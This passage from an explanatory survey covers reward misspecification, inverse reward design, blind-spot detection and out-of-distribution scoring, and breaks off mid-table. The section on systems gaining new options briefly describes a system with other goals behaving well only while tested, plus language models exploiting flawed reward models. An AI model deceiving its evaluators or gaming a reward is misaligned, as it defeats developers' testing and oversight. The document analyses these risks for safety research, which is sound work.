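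Defining the worst case is also difficult because it depends on the baseline used to count lava. Suppose every route crosses some lava. Before lava is counted, route A scores −12 and route B scores −4. A crosses one lava square and B crosses two, and the weight on each square is either −10 or +1. The worst cases are −22 for A and −24 for B, so the robot takes A. If we instead count lava relative to route B, B has 0 squares and A has −1. For any fixed weight, the difference between the routes is the same as before. But the worst case is now −4 for B and −13 for A (at a weight of +1, A's −1 square subtracts a point), so the robot takes B.

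A worst-case planner therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several and got the best results by measuring features relative to their average in training, which makes the robot default to familiar behaviour. They think this worked because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that a familiar kind of route usually existed. Using the robot's starting position as the reference point would instead encourage it to stay put when it is very unsure.

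They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. For example, the sample might contain one reward function that penalises lava and another that penalises ice, but none that penalises both. Taking the worst case at each step then accounts for both dangers, while taking it over the whole route can account for only one.

### The Lavaland experiment

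Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, target squares and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the easier versions, the robot had either a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, or two sensors that agreed throughout training. At test time, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. Proxies based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the posterior gave neither more weight, and the worst-case planner headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. The method reliably avoided lava in these simple settings, whereas a robot that took the proxy literally could drive into it.

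The harder versions had no indicator for lava. Each square produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a linear proxy reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The results were much like those with explicit indicators. Lava produced combinations of numbers that the training terrains did not, so the proxy left lava's reward undetermined. Reward functions that implicitly penalised lava were about as likely as the one the designer wrote, and the planner took them into account.

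In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attached the rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier had to put lava in one of the three classes, and a single square labelled "target" was enough to attract the robot. If each lava square had a 10% chance of getting that label and a map had ten of them, at least one would be labelled "target" on 65% of maps. The inference was also harder, because the training behaviour now depended on class labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers. The method had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and estimate its uncertainty.

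This result matters for real systems, which often pass their observations through a classifier before planning. Lavaland makes the problem easier in another way, because lava changed what the robot observed even though it had no indicator. Missing context may not change what a system observes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions are linear and that the prior must include a reasonable approximation to the true reward function. If the robot's input described each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would match what Alice wants. They also assume that designers make random errors, although real designers may consistently forget the same sort of thing.

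### Asking the designer

The designer, Alice, could also tell the robot the true weight of lava before it set off. The robot would then take the detour if the weight were −10 and the short route otherwise. Its average reward would be −5, compared with −7 if it planned with the mean weight and −8 if it planned for the worst case.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed a way to ask such questions while the designer is still working on the reward. In its example, Alice is setting up an assistant to buy flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first proxy counts only the price, so the assistant picks a $6 flight over the $7 nonstop flight she prefers. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks the right flight, and she stops there. The next time, it buys an overnight flight, because she never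 had a reason to penalise one.

Ordinary inverse reward design would not be enough here, because the proxy shows only which flight is best in training. In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the program asks Alice to choose from a small set of reward functions, sometimes all bad. For instance, it might ask her to choose between a reward that leads to a cheap overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her answer shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

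The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain given the true reward. The subtraction steers it away from questions that Alice would answer almost at random. In one test, five questions using randomly chosen small sets were enough to produce better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the questions carefully improved the results further. However, the designers in these experiments were simulated with the method's own model of how people answer.

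The method also does not solve the lava problem. Alice judges each reward function by the behaviour it produces in training, and no behaviour there involves lava. Mindermann and colleagues recognise this and suggest actively designing the training environments as well. One square of lava in a training environment would be enough to ask Alice about it, but someone would have to think of adding it, or a program would have to generate it.

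Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, made it easier to use a wider range of environments. Normally, a designer has to find one reward function that works in all of them, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate proxy for each environment, then multiplied the likelihoods:

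$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i).$$

In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward function, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. But participants in the grid-world study had to reproduce a behaviour that the researchers showed them, so the study measured how well people convey a known goal, not whether they would remember everything that matters to them.

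### When none of the available rewards fits

In the examples so far, the true reward has been in the set that the robot considers. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked how a robot could detect that the true reward is outside that set. They worked with an arm that carries cups in a kitchen and learns from people who move it by hand. A person may care about something that none of the robot's features describe, such as keeping the cup upright.

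Their solution applies the same kind of model to a person's movements. If $C_\theta$ is the cost of a movement under objective $\theta$, the probability of the movement is proportional to $e^{-\beta C_\theta}$. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the objective and treat it as a measure of how well the objective explains what the person did.

Suppose a robot arm can take three paths: low over the table, wide of the laptop, or well away from the person. The robot considers two objectives, "stay near the table" and "avoid the laptop". Under each, the matching path has a penalty of 0 and the other two have a penalty of 2. The person demonstrates the third path. If $\beta$ is fixed at 2, this path has a probability of 1.8% under both objectives, so the robot still assigns each objective a probability of 50%. Neither objective explains the demonstration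 well, but the even split makes it look as if the robot only needs more data to choose between them.

Now let $\beta$ be either 2 or 0, with equal probability. At $\beta = 0$, the person moves at random and takes each path with probability one third. After the demonstration, the robot assigns 95% probability to $\beta = 0$ under every objective it considers. It should conclude that it cannot explain the person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues suggest flagging the problem when the most likely $\beta$ falls below a threshold for every available objective.

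In one example, a robot could represent efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated perfect demonstration of staying near the table, the robot identified the right objective with the highest available $\beta$. It also identified the right objective from a real person's imperfect demonstration, but with a lower $\beta$. When a perfect demonstration was meant to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot could not represent, its belief spread almost evenly across all the objectives at the lowest values of $\beta$.

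This calculation is too slow when a person pushes the arm during a task, so Bobu and colleagues instead compare the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features in the robot's model. The estimate of $\beta$ is inversely proportional to the difference between the two squared forces. If a downward push has a squared force of 1.1 where 1.0 would have been enough, the difference is 0.1. If a mostly sideways push has a squared force of 4.0 and moves the cup the same distance towards the table, the difference is 3.0 and the estimate is 30 times lower. In the second case, the person was probably trying to do something other than lower the cup.

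In a demonstration, a person pushed a robot's arm to keep a mug upright, but the only feature in the robot's model of the goal was distance from the table. With a fixed $\beta$, the robot took the pushes as evidence about the table, learned a false preference and began to oscillate. It largely ignored the pushes when $\beta$ was estimated instead. It still did not learn that the mug should be upright, but it learned much less that was false.

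A low $\beta$ may mean that a feature is missing, but a clumsy person would produce one too. Bobu and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, in which a feature is missing but an available objective happens to explain the person's behaviour well enough. If moving the cup away from the person also brings it closer to the table, the robot may conclude that the goal is to bring the cup closer to the table. Giving the robot more features makes such coincidences more likely, so it needs more varied demonstrations before every available objective fails to explain at least one of them. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

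### Features whose importance changes

A robot may also have the right feature but give it the wrong weight in a new context. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) give the example of a robot moving around a stove. The robot can pass over the stove when it's off but should keep its distance when it's hot. The person's preference for safety over speed hasn't changed, so learning a new reward function for each temperature would waste data.

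The robot instead learns a *calibrated feature*, which adjusts an existing feature according to the rest of the state. If the feature is distance from the stove, the calibrated version would give every distance the same value when the stove is cold. To train it, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects the feature. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which teaches the robot when the feature is irrelevant. The overall reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features.

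In simulations of a robot arm, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. In a study with 12 people, participants thought the calibrated features matched their wishes better than the original ones. When the robot carried a utensil that could be blunt or sharp, six participants wanted broadly the same relationship between its sharpness and its distance from people, while the other six described five different variations. A designer who guesses how context should affect behaviour may therefore be right for only some users.

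The state must include the context, such as the stove's temperature in these simulations, but no one has to label it as context for the robot. The method also missed some cases it was meant to capture. With a full range of temperatures and randomly chosen questions, it failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off.

### A perfect fit can still be wrong

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies a problem in which the inferred reward explains a person's behaviour perfectly but is still wrong. A check based on $\beta$ would miss this error because it only flags behaviour that the inferred reward explains poorly.

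Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions follow from their preferences. The standard models assume that people act optimally or nearly so. Skalse (2025) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that psychology and machine learning can improve these models but will never make them exact. This might not matter if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward.

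Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee holds for two basic parts of the model. The first is the discount rate $\gamma$, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. For any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The added terms cancel along a route, apart from a constant that depends on where it starts, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether they are there.

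The cancellation works only at the right discount rate. Suppose an algorithm assumes $\gamma = 0.99$ and infers a reward that includes such terms, but the person's actual rate is 0.98. The terms then leave a remainder of $(0.99 - 0.98)\,\Phi(s')$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, the inferred reward contains a spurious bonus of 10 for entering it. Even if the gap between the two rates is smaller, a large enough $\Phi$ produces the same bonus.

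A similar argument applies to the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot turning on a wet floor slips 10% of the time. A reward of 0 whether or not it slips has the same average as a reward of +100 for success and −900 for a slip, so the two lead to the same behaviour. If the true chance of slipping is 11%, the second reward averages −10, and a robot using it would give up something of value to avoid a turn that nobody minds.

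For either kind of error, however small, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. By contrast, assuming the wrong $\beta$ does no such harm, because it only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. (Bobu and colleagues can use $\beta$ as a measure of fit only because they hold the overall size of the weights fixed.)

These theorems concern the worst case among all possible reward functions, including bizarre ones with enormous bonuses in arbitrary states. Skalse and Abate note that excluding such functions might restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward is not excluded too. They also suggest a probabilistic version of the analysis, which could help show how often serious errors occur. Until then, a good fit to human behaviour does not justify trusting an inferred reward in a new setting, especially one where actions have different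 effects than the algorithm assumed, such as a room with a more slippery floor.

### When the system gains new options

Context can also change because the system itself becomes more capable. Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans that it can find and carry out, $U$ its learned utility and $V$ what its designers value. It chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi].$$

Adding plans to $\Pi$ can only raise the highest achievable value of $U$, but it can lower $V$ without limit. For example, a reward for collecting dirt suits a robot vacuum cleaner only until the robot can empty its own container.

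Some AI safety researchers use the term *context disaster* for cases where a system behaves well during development but stops doing so once it is more capable. They expect this to be common because designers tend to fix each fault as it appears, and a system with more options may then find the nearest alternative that nobody has blocked.

Engineers can test a system while it is weak and release it only if it behaves well, but the test's statistical guarantee no longer applies once the system has a larger set of plans to choose from, because that changes the distribution of situations it faces. The test is more informative the more similar the new situations are to the tested ones, and people disagree about how similar they are.

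Testing is even less informative if the system can model its testers. A system with the intended goals would behave well during a test, but so would a system with other goals if it expected its developers to correct any misbehaviour. If both would pass 99% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds of which one is being tested. This part of the argument applies only to outward behaviour, so evidence about a system's internal reasoning could still distinguish the two systems. It also assumes the system is capable of strategic deception, whereas the vacuum cleaner example assumes only that there is an easier way to collect dirt.

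Inverse reward design offers a partial answer, because the training environment $\tilde M$ includes the actions available at the time. When the vacuum cleaner could not empty itself, collecting more dirt always left the floor cleaner, so the robot cannot infer from the proxy whether the designer wanted dirt collected or a clean floor. A worst-case planner would therefore look for plans that achieve both. As with lava, this works only if the robot represents the state of the floor separately from the dirt it has collected.

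The same problem can arise with the reward models that developers use to train language models. A reward model reads a response and returns a score. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, with the same formula that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use for pairs of robot states:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

The choices constrain the score $r$ only through differences between the responses that people compared. If the more accurate answer in every pair was also the longer one, a model that rewards length would fit the data as well as one that rewards accuracy. It would also score a very long and entirely false answer, with no sign that people had never judged anything like it.

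Searching harder for high scores makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose a language model has a 0.1% chance of writing an unfamiliar kind of response that the reward model mistakenly scores above all others. If it writes 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it returns a response of this kind rises to 63%. Developers could train several reward models and use the lowest score, much as the robot in Lavaland plans for the worst case. That would help only if the models scored the unfamiliar response differently, which they would not do if they had all learned to reward length from the same comparisons.

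## Finding the errors a system makes with confidence

A system's confidence comes from the same model and data as its errors. Finding a confident error therefore takes outside information, usually from a person who can tell whether the output is right.

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues developed a way to use this information for agents that train in a simulator. In their example, an agent learns to turn and stop properly in a driving simulator that has no emergency vehicles, and its state has no feature for ambulances. On a real road, the agent can't distinguish a scene with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator won't help, because no ambulance appears there.

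Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* that the agent's uncertainty estimates don't help either, because they rest on the same incomplete state and are therefore misleading. Outlier detection doesn't help because the agent lacks the features that set the ambulance apart.

### What counts as a blind spot

Many real states $s_{\text{real}}$ can correspond to one state $s_{\text{sim}}$ as the agent sees it. Let $A(s_{\text{real}}, a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in the real state and 0 if it is acceptable. A state is a *blind spot* if the agent's policy chooses an unacceptable action in at least one of the real states behind it:

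$$B(s_{\text{sim}}) = 1 \iff \exists\, s_{\text{real}} \mapsto s_{\text{sim}} \ \text{such that}\ A\big(s_{\text{real}}, \pi(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1.$$

The definition does not depend on frequency. A state that hides an ambulance once in a million drives is as much a blind spot as one that hides an ambulance every second drive. The probability that a state is a blind spot therefore differs from the probability that the agent will make a mistake the next time it visits that state.

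Retraining the policy on real roads would not solve the problem, because the policy would still lack the context to tell similar vehicles apart and would have to stop for all of them or none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead train a second model to predict which states are blind spots, so that the agent can request help in those states.

### Why safe labels prove little

The predictions depend on labels from an *oracle*, a source of correct judgements that sees the real state. The oracle could be a person or a machine with better sensors. If it finds the agent's action unacceptable even once, the state is certainly a blind spot, but the state may still be one if the oracle finds the action acceptable.

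Suppose 2% of the real situations behind a state contain an ambulance. The probability that 50 random checks all come back safe is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and it would take 149 checks to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one ambulance. An engineer who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the state is a blind spot of this kind should still put that chance at about 4% after 50 safe checks. These figures assume that the checks are a random sample, which they won't be if the oracle only drives at quiet times of day.

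Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this problem *state representation noise*. It affects every kind of feedback, because the oracle judges real states but the agent can only attach the labels to the states it observes.

Demonstrations are the easiest feedback to collect, but they add a second kind of noise. In a *correction*, the oracle watches the agent and interrupts when it does something unacceptable. In a *demonstration*, the oracle does the task while the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. A difference may mean that the agent was about to make a mistake, or that both actions were fine, such as overtaking a slow car and staying behind it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the second case *action mismatch noise*. Unlike state representation noise, which gives false reassurance, it produces false alarms.

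### From noisy labels to a map of risk

To combine the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a form of *expectation maximisation*. The algorithm starts by using each state's average label as a guess at whether that state is a blind spot. It uses these guesses to estimate how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and other states produce each label. It then uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

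Suppose it has estimated that 20% of states are blind spots, that a blind spot produces an "unacceptable" label 30% of the time, and that a safe state does so 10% of the time because of harmless mismatches. One state has five labels, two of them "unacceptable". By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7^3}{0.2 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7^3 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9^3} \approx 0.51.$$

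A majority vote would have classified the state as safe. With corrections, a safe state never produces an "unacceptable" label, so the algorithm fixes that rate at zero, and a single such label is enough to show that the state is unsafe.

The algorithm applies the same rates to every blind spot, so it clears the rarest dangers too quickly. A blind spot that produces "unacceptable" labels 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of giving ten safe labels in a row. If the danger is an ambulance that is present just 2% of the time, the chance is 82%.

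The next step extends the results to states that the oracle never visited. Blind spots are usually rare, and if they make up 5% of states, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 95% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are equal in size, then train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Because the repetition makes blind spots look more common than they are, the team holds back 30% of the data and picks the cutoff at which the share of flagged states matches the share of blind spots in the training data. When the agent acts in the real environment, it asks the oracle what to do in every state above the cutoff.

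### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games, each with a training version and a "real" version. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the real version, some of the fruit on the right side of the screen is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. The agent can see where the fruit is but not what kind it is. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and earns a small bonus for flying high. The real version adds copper pipes, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near one that is close to the ground. The agent cannot see what a pipe is made of.

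The oracle was a program that had learned the real version with full information. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to the worse mistakes. The researchers compared expectation maximisation with a majority vote and with giving the classifier every raw label. Expectation maximisation did much better than both when the oracle labelled randomly chosen states, but it only matched the majority vote when the labels came from a lenient oracle's demonstrations.

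The source of the labels made a large difference. The F1 scores below are for Catcher, on states that the oracle had not labelled. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the model flags, and its maximum is 1.

| Source of labels | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
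| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 |

Feedback on random states gave the best results, but people don't give feedback that way. Demonstrations did poorly with a lenient oracle because an expert moves away from bad fruit early and never shows the agent what happens near it. Having the oracle review the mismatches removed false alarms but lowered the score. Far from the fruit, the agent's different action was acceptable, so the review changed most warnings to "safe" and left few examples of blind spots to learn from.

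In FlappyBird, the researchers measured the reward when the agent used its blind-spot model to decide when to ask.

| When the agent asks | Strict oracle: reward (share of steps) | Lenient oracle: reward (share of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.69 (100%) | 12.66 (100%) |
| Never | −318.77 (0%) | −316.17 (0%) |
| Model from corrections | −147.21 (21%) | −125.44 (14%) |
| Model from demonstrations, actions compared | −197.84 (20%) | −186.46 (23%) |
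| Model from demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | −151.15 (25%) | −373.46 (5%) |

With corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent asked for help on 14% of steps and recovered 58% of the reward it lost by never asking. This usefully reduced the demand on the oracle's time, but the agent still lost far more reward than one that always asked. With reviewed demonstrations from the same oracle, it did worse than if it had never asked. The review had marked the opening moves as safe, so the agent did not ask in time and flew high.

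In the 2020 follow-up, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that imperfect demonstrations could work better than perfect ones because the labels were more varied. They also improved the method by adding a few corrections to the demonstrations and extending each correction to the states the agent would probably have reached next, so that an agent can learn about a dangerous region without entering it.

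### Paying people to find the errors

The search for confident errors began with classifiers. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) consider a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which are fewer than 0.1% of all pages. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one page of hate speech that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged. Reviewing the pages the classifier is least certain about would find more errors, but those would be known unknowns rather than confident errors.

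Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would misclassify. They needed several attempts to get the payments right. At first, workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, but they had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers showed them the classifier's result immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

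For comparison, student reviewers checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of classifier confidence. They found errors in 16% of the pages for an adult-content classifier and 9% for a hate-speech classifier. Of the pages workers submitted to Beat the Machine, more than 25% and 27%, respectively, were errors. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

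The percentages don't reflect equal effort, since a worker could try a page, see that the classifier got it right and not submit it. They also don't measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. The two searches found different kinds of errors, which is a more persuasive result. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the workers' pages, and it classified other pages from the same collection well, so the errors followed a pattern. But it did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' pages.

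*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives the workers more guidance. Its method learns simple rules that approximate how a classifier reaches its confident predictions, then shows each worker a rule and challenges them to find cases where the rule fails.

### Searching a collection of unlabelled cases

Beat the Machine relies on people to search for the errors, whereas Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use an algorithm to choose the cases and ask people only for the correct labels. In their example, a classifier learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It can tell the dogs from the cats by colour alone, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

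The algorithm needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores for a collection of new cases. It first sorts the confidently labeled cases into groups with similar features and confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. If the classifier is wrong about one case in a group, it is more likely to be wrong about the others too.

It then has to choose between groups where it has already found errors and groups it has hardly examined. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which takes its name from a gambler choosing between slot machines. After one look at each group, the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

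$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average payoff from group $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of cases checked in it, and $t$ is the total number checked. For example, suppose that 8 of 20 pictures in one group were errors and 1 of 5 in another. Ignoring the cost of labelling, the scores are about $0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97$ and $0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33$, so the algorithm looks at the less familiar group next.

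The full version also accounts for groups running out, since the algorithm never checks a case twice. It gives an old result less weight as the group shrinks. For example, if 40 pictures remained at the time of the result and 20 remain now, the result counts half as much.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They counted any prediction above 65% as confident, a low threshold, and allowed the search to check 20% of the confident predictions. The entropy of the errors across groups was 32–37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. For example, errors spread evenly over 16 groups have an entropy of 4 bits, and a 35% reduction would make them as concentrated as errors spread evenly over about six groups.

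The complete search did better than checking random cases, the least confident cases, or the cases furthest from the training data. In the pictures, it concentrated on a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and checked few of the white cats. But it can find only errors on cases already in the collection. A worker in Beat the Machine could submit a picture of a white dog even if the collection had none.

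### Automating the search

Programs can now do parts of this work, including writing the test cases. *FailureAtlas* (2025) explores the failures of systems that generate pictures from text. It builds descriptions from simple concepts and stops extending a description once the system fails on it. It found 247,430 groups of errors among 439,467 combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, and 439,942 among 1,040,415 for the newer SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo is more robust but had more recorded failures because the search could go further before stopping, so the raw count is a poor measure of reliability. The failure rates, 56.3% and 42.3%, are more informative, though they also depend on which combinations the search reached.

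*ProbeLLM* (2026) does something similar for language models. It starts from existing benchmarks, generates new questions and answers, and groups the resulting failures. It found high error rates in both proprietary and open-weight models. Models with higher error rates had more groups of failures (correlation 0.864). *ProbeLLM* takes this as evidence that the number of groups reflects how varied the failures are, but more errors would tend to fall into more groups anyway.

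Other tools look for the pattern behind errors that people have already found. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person label only a few chosen examples as belonging to a pattern or not, then learns to recognise the rest. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes hypotheses about when a vision system that locates objects fails, uses a model trained on images and text to match each hypothesis to image regions, and then tests the hypothesis statistically.

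The statistical test matters because an automated search tries so many descriptions. If a program tests 1,000 descriptions that have nothing to do with the errors, about 50 will look significant at the 5% level by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore requires proposing and validating a failure pattern in separate steps. An engineer could run the search on half of the data and test the best descriptions on the other half.

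These tools look for errors of every kind, so someone who wants only the high-confidence errors still has to filter by confidence. The tools also rely on another model or a benchmark for the right answers. If the model that supplies the answers makes the same mistake as the model under test, the tool will record that mistake as a success.

### When no feature gives the error away

Ramakrishnan et al. and Lakkaraju et al. both assume that errors correlate with features the system can observe. An agent with no ambulance detector may still observe a vehicle's size and colour. Suppose 2% of scenes contain an ambulance, large white vehicles appear in 10% of scenes, and those scenes include 80% of the ambulances. The chance of an ambulance is then 16% in scenes with a large white vehicle and about 0.4% elsewhere. If the agent asks for help whenever it sees a large white vehicle, it asks in 10%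 of scenes and gets help with 80% of the ambulances.

If ambulances are unrelated to anything the agent observes, the risk is 2% in every scene. Asking in a tenth of scenes then covers a tenth of the ambulances, whichever scenes the agent chooses. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no learning algorithm can do better than blind search in this case. More labels would improve the estimate of the overall risk but would not help the agent decide when to ask.

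The experiments do little to show how often the assumption holds, because most of them were set up so that it would. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right-hand side, and the agent observes the fruit's position. In FlappyBird, the dangerous pipes are near the ground, and the agent observes their height. Lakkaraju and colleagues created the errors in three of their four datasets by removing whole subgroups from the training data. For the fourth, the Amazon data, they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The errors in Beat the Machine were not engineered, but they still followed a pattern. However, a worker who finds one page that fools the classifier has a reason to submit similar pages, which would produce a pattern even if the classifier's errors were widely scattered.

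A second sensor can supply the missing correlation. Suppose a microphone picks up a siren for 90% of ambulances and gives a false signal in 1% of other scenes. The agent would then ask in fewer than 3% of scenes, including 90% of those with ambulances. With enough examples, it could also learn to pull over without asking, because the siren signal would distinguish the two situations. Not every car needs the sensor. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a machine with different sensors could act as the oracle, since lidar measures shape but not colour and a camera does the opposite.

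Sometimes an agent can observe a feature it needs but has learned to ignore it. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) look for such features in human demonstrations. They fit a model that predicts a person's actions from everything the agent can observe, then discard the features that add nothing to those the agent already uses. They label a state a blind spot if one of the remaining features is present and the person and the agent would act differently.

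They tested this on a simulated motorway where the agent had never encountered ambulances and the human driver, also a simulated policy, had never encountered trucks. A second model predicted the human's blind spots, and whichever driver had the lower predicted risk took control. With enough demonstrations, the pair did about as well as they would have with the best possible handover rule.

The researchers had to choose the blind-spot model's features carefully. Trees were green in the agent's simulator and red everywhere else. When given every available feature, the model treated red trees as a sign of danger and constantly handed control to the human. A wider set of features is more likely to include the one that matters, but it also gives the model more irrelevant differences to react to.

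A partial detector is still useful. If a noisy feature identifies 30% of ambulances, the agent can hand over control for those, though it will drive past the other 70%. The method misses blind spots that the agent and the human share. If neither recognises an unmarked emergency vehicle, both keep driving, and because their actions match, the state is never labelled a blind spot.

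## Scoring how far an input lies from the training data

The blind-spot models relied on an oracle to judge some of the agent's actions, but most detectors for single inputs need only the trained network and its training data. They compute a score $s(x)$ that is higher for more familiar inputs, and the system flags inputs that score below a threshold.

A one-dimensional example shows how the main scores differ. Suppose a network reduces every picture to a single number $x$. Cats cluster around −1 and dogs around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the trained classifier reports

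$$P(\text{dog} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}.$$

At $x = 1$, the centre of the dog class, it reports "dog" at 88%. At $x = 10$ it reports "dog" at 99.9999998%, although that input lies 18 standard deviations from the nearest class. (A slope of 8 instead of 2 would fit these classes best, but any positive slope has the same effect.)

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, now known as *maximum softmax probability*. It is the classifier's confidence in its top label:

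$$s(x) = \max_c P(y = c \mid x).$$

The classifier already produces this number, so using it as a score takes almost no extra computation. In the example, the input at 10 scores as more familiar than any real dog.

A classifier computes its percentages from one raw number per class, called a *logit* and written $\ell_c$. It exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which removes any information about how large they were overall. The *energy score* keeps that information:

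$$s(x) = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

Logits of 5 and 1 give the same 98% confidence as logits of 2 and −2, but the energy scores are 5.02 and 2.02. The energy score is therefore useful when out-of-scope inputs produce low logits for every class. It doesn't help in the one-dimensional example, where the logits are $x$ and $-x$, so the score rises from 1.13 at $x = 1$ to 10 at $x = 10$.

### Distance from the training examples

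Distance scores use the network's *features* $e(x)$, the list of numbers that the last layer receives before it computes the logits. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, engineers run the training set through the network once and record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features around those averages. The score is

$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c).$$

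The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each difference relative to the normal variation in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a difference of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first and 25 for the second.

The *nearest-neighbour score* is minus the distance from $e(x)$ to the features of the $k$-th closest training example. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it works even if the features of a class form an irregular shape. Using the tenth neighbour, for example, instead of the first prevents a single odd training example from giving an out-of-scope input a high score.

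Here are the scores for three inputs in the example, along with the density of the training data at each point.

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 10$ |
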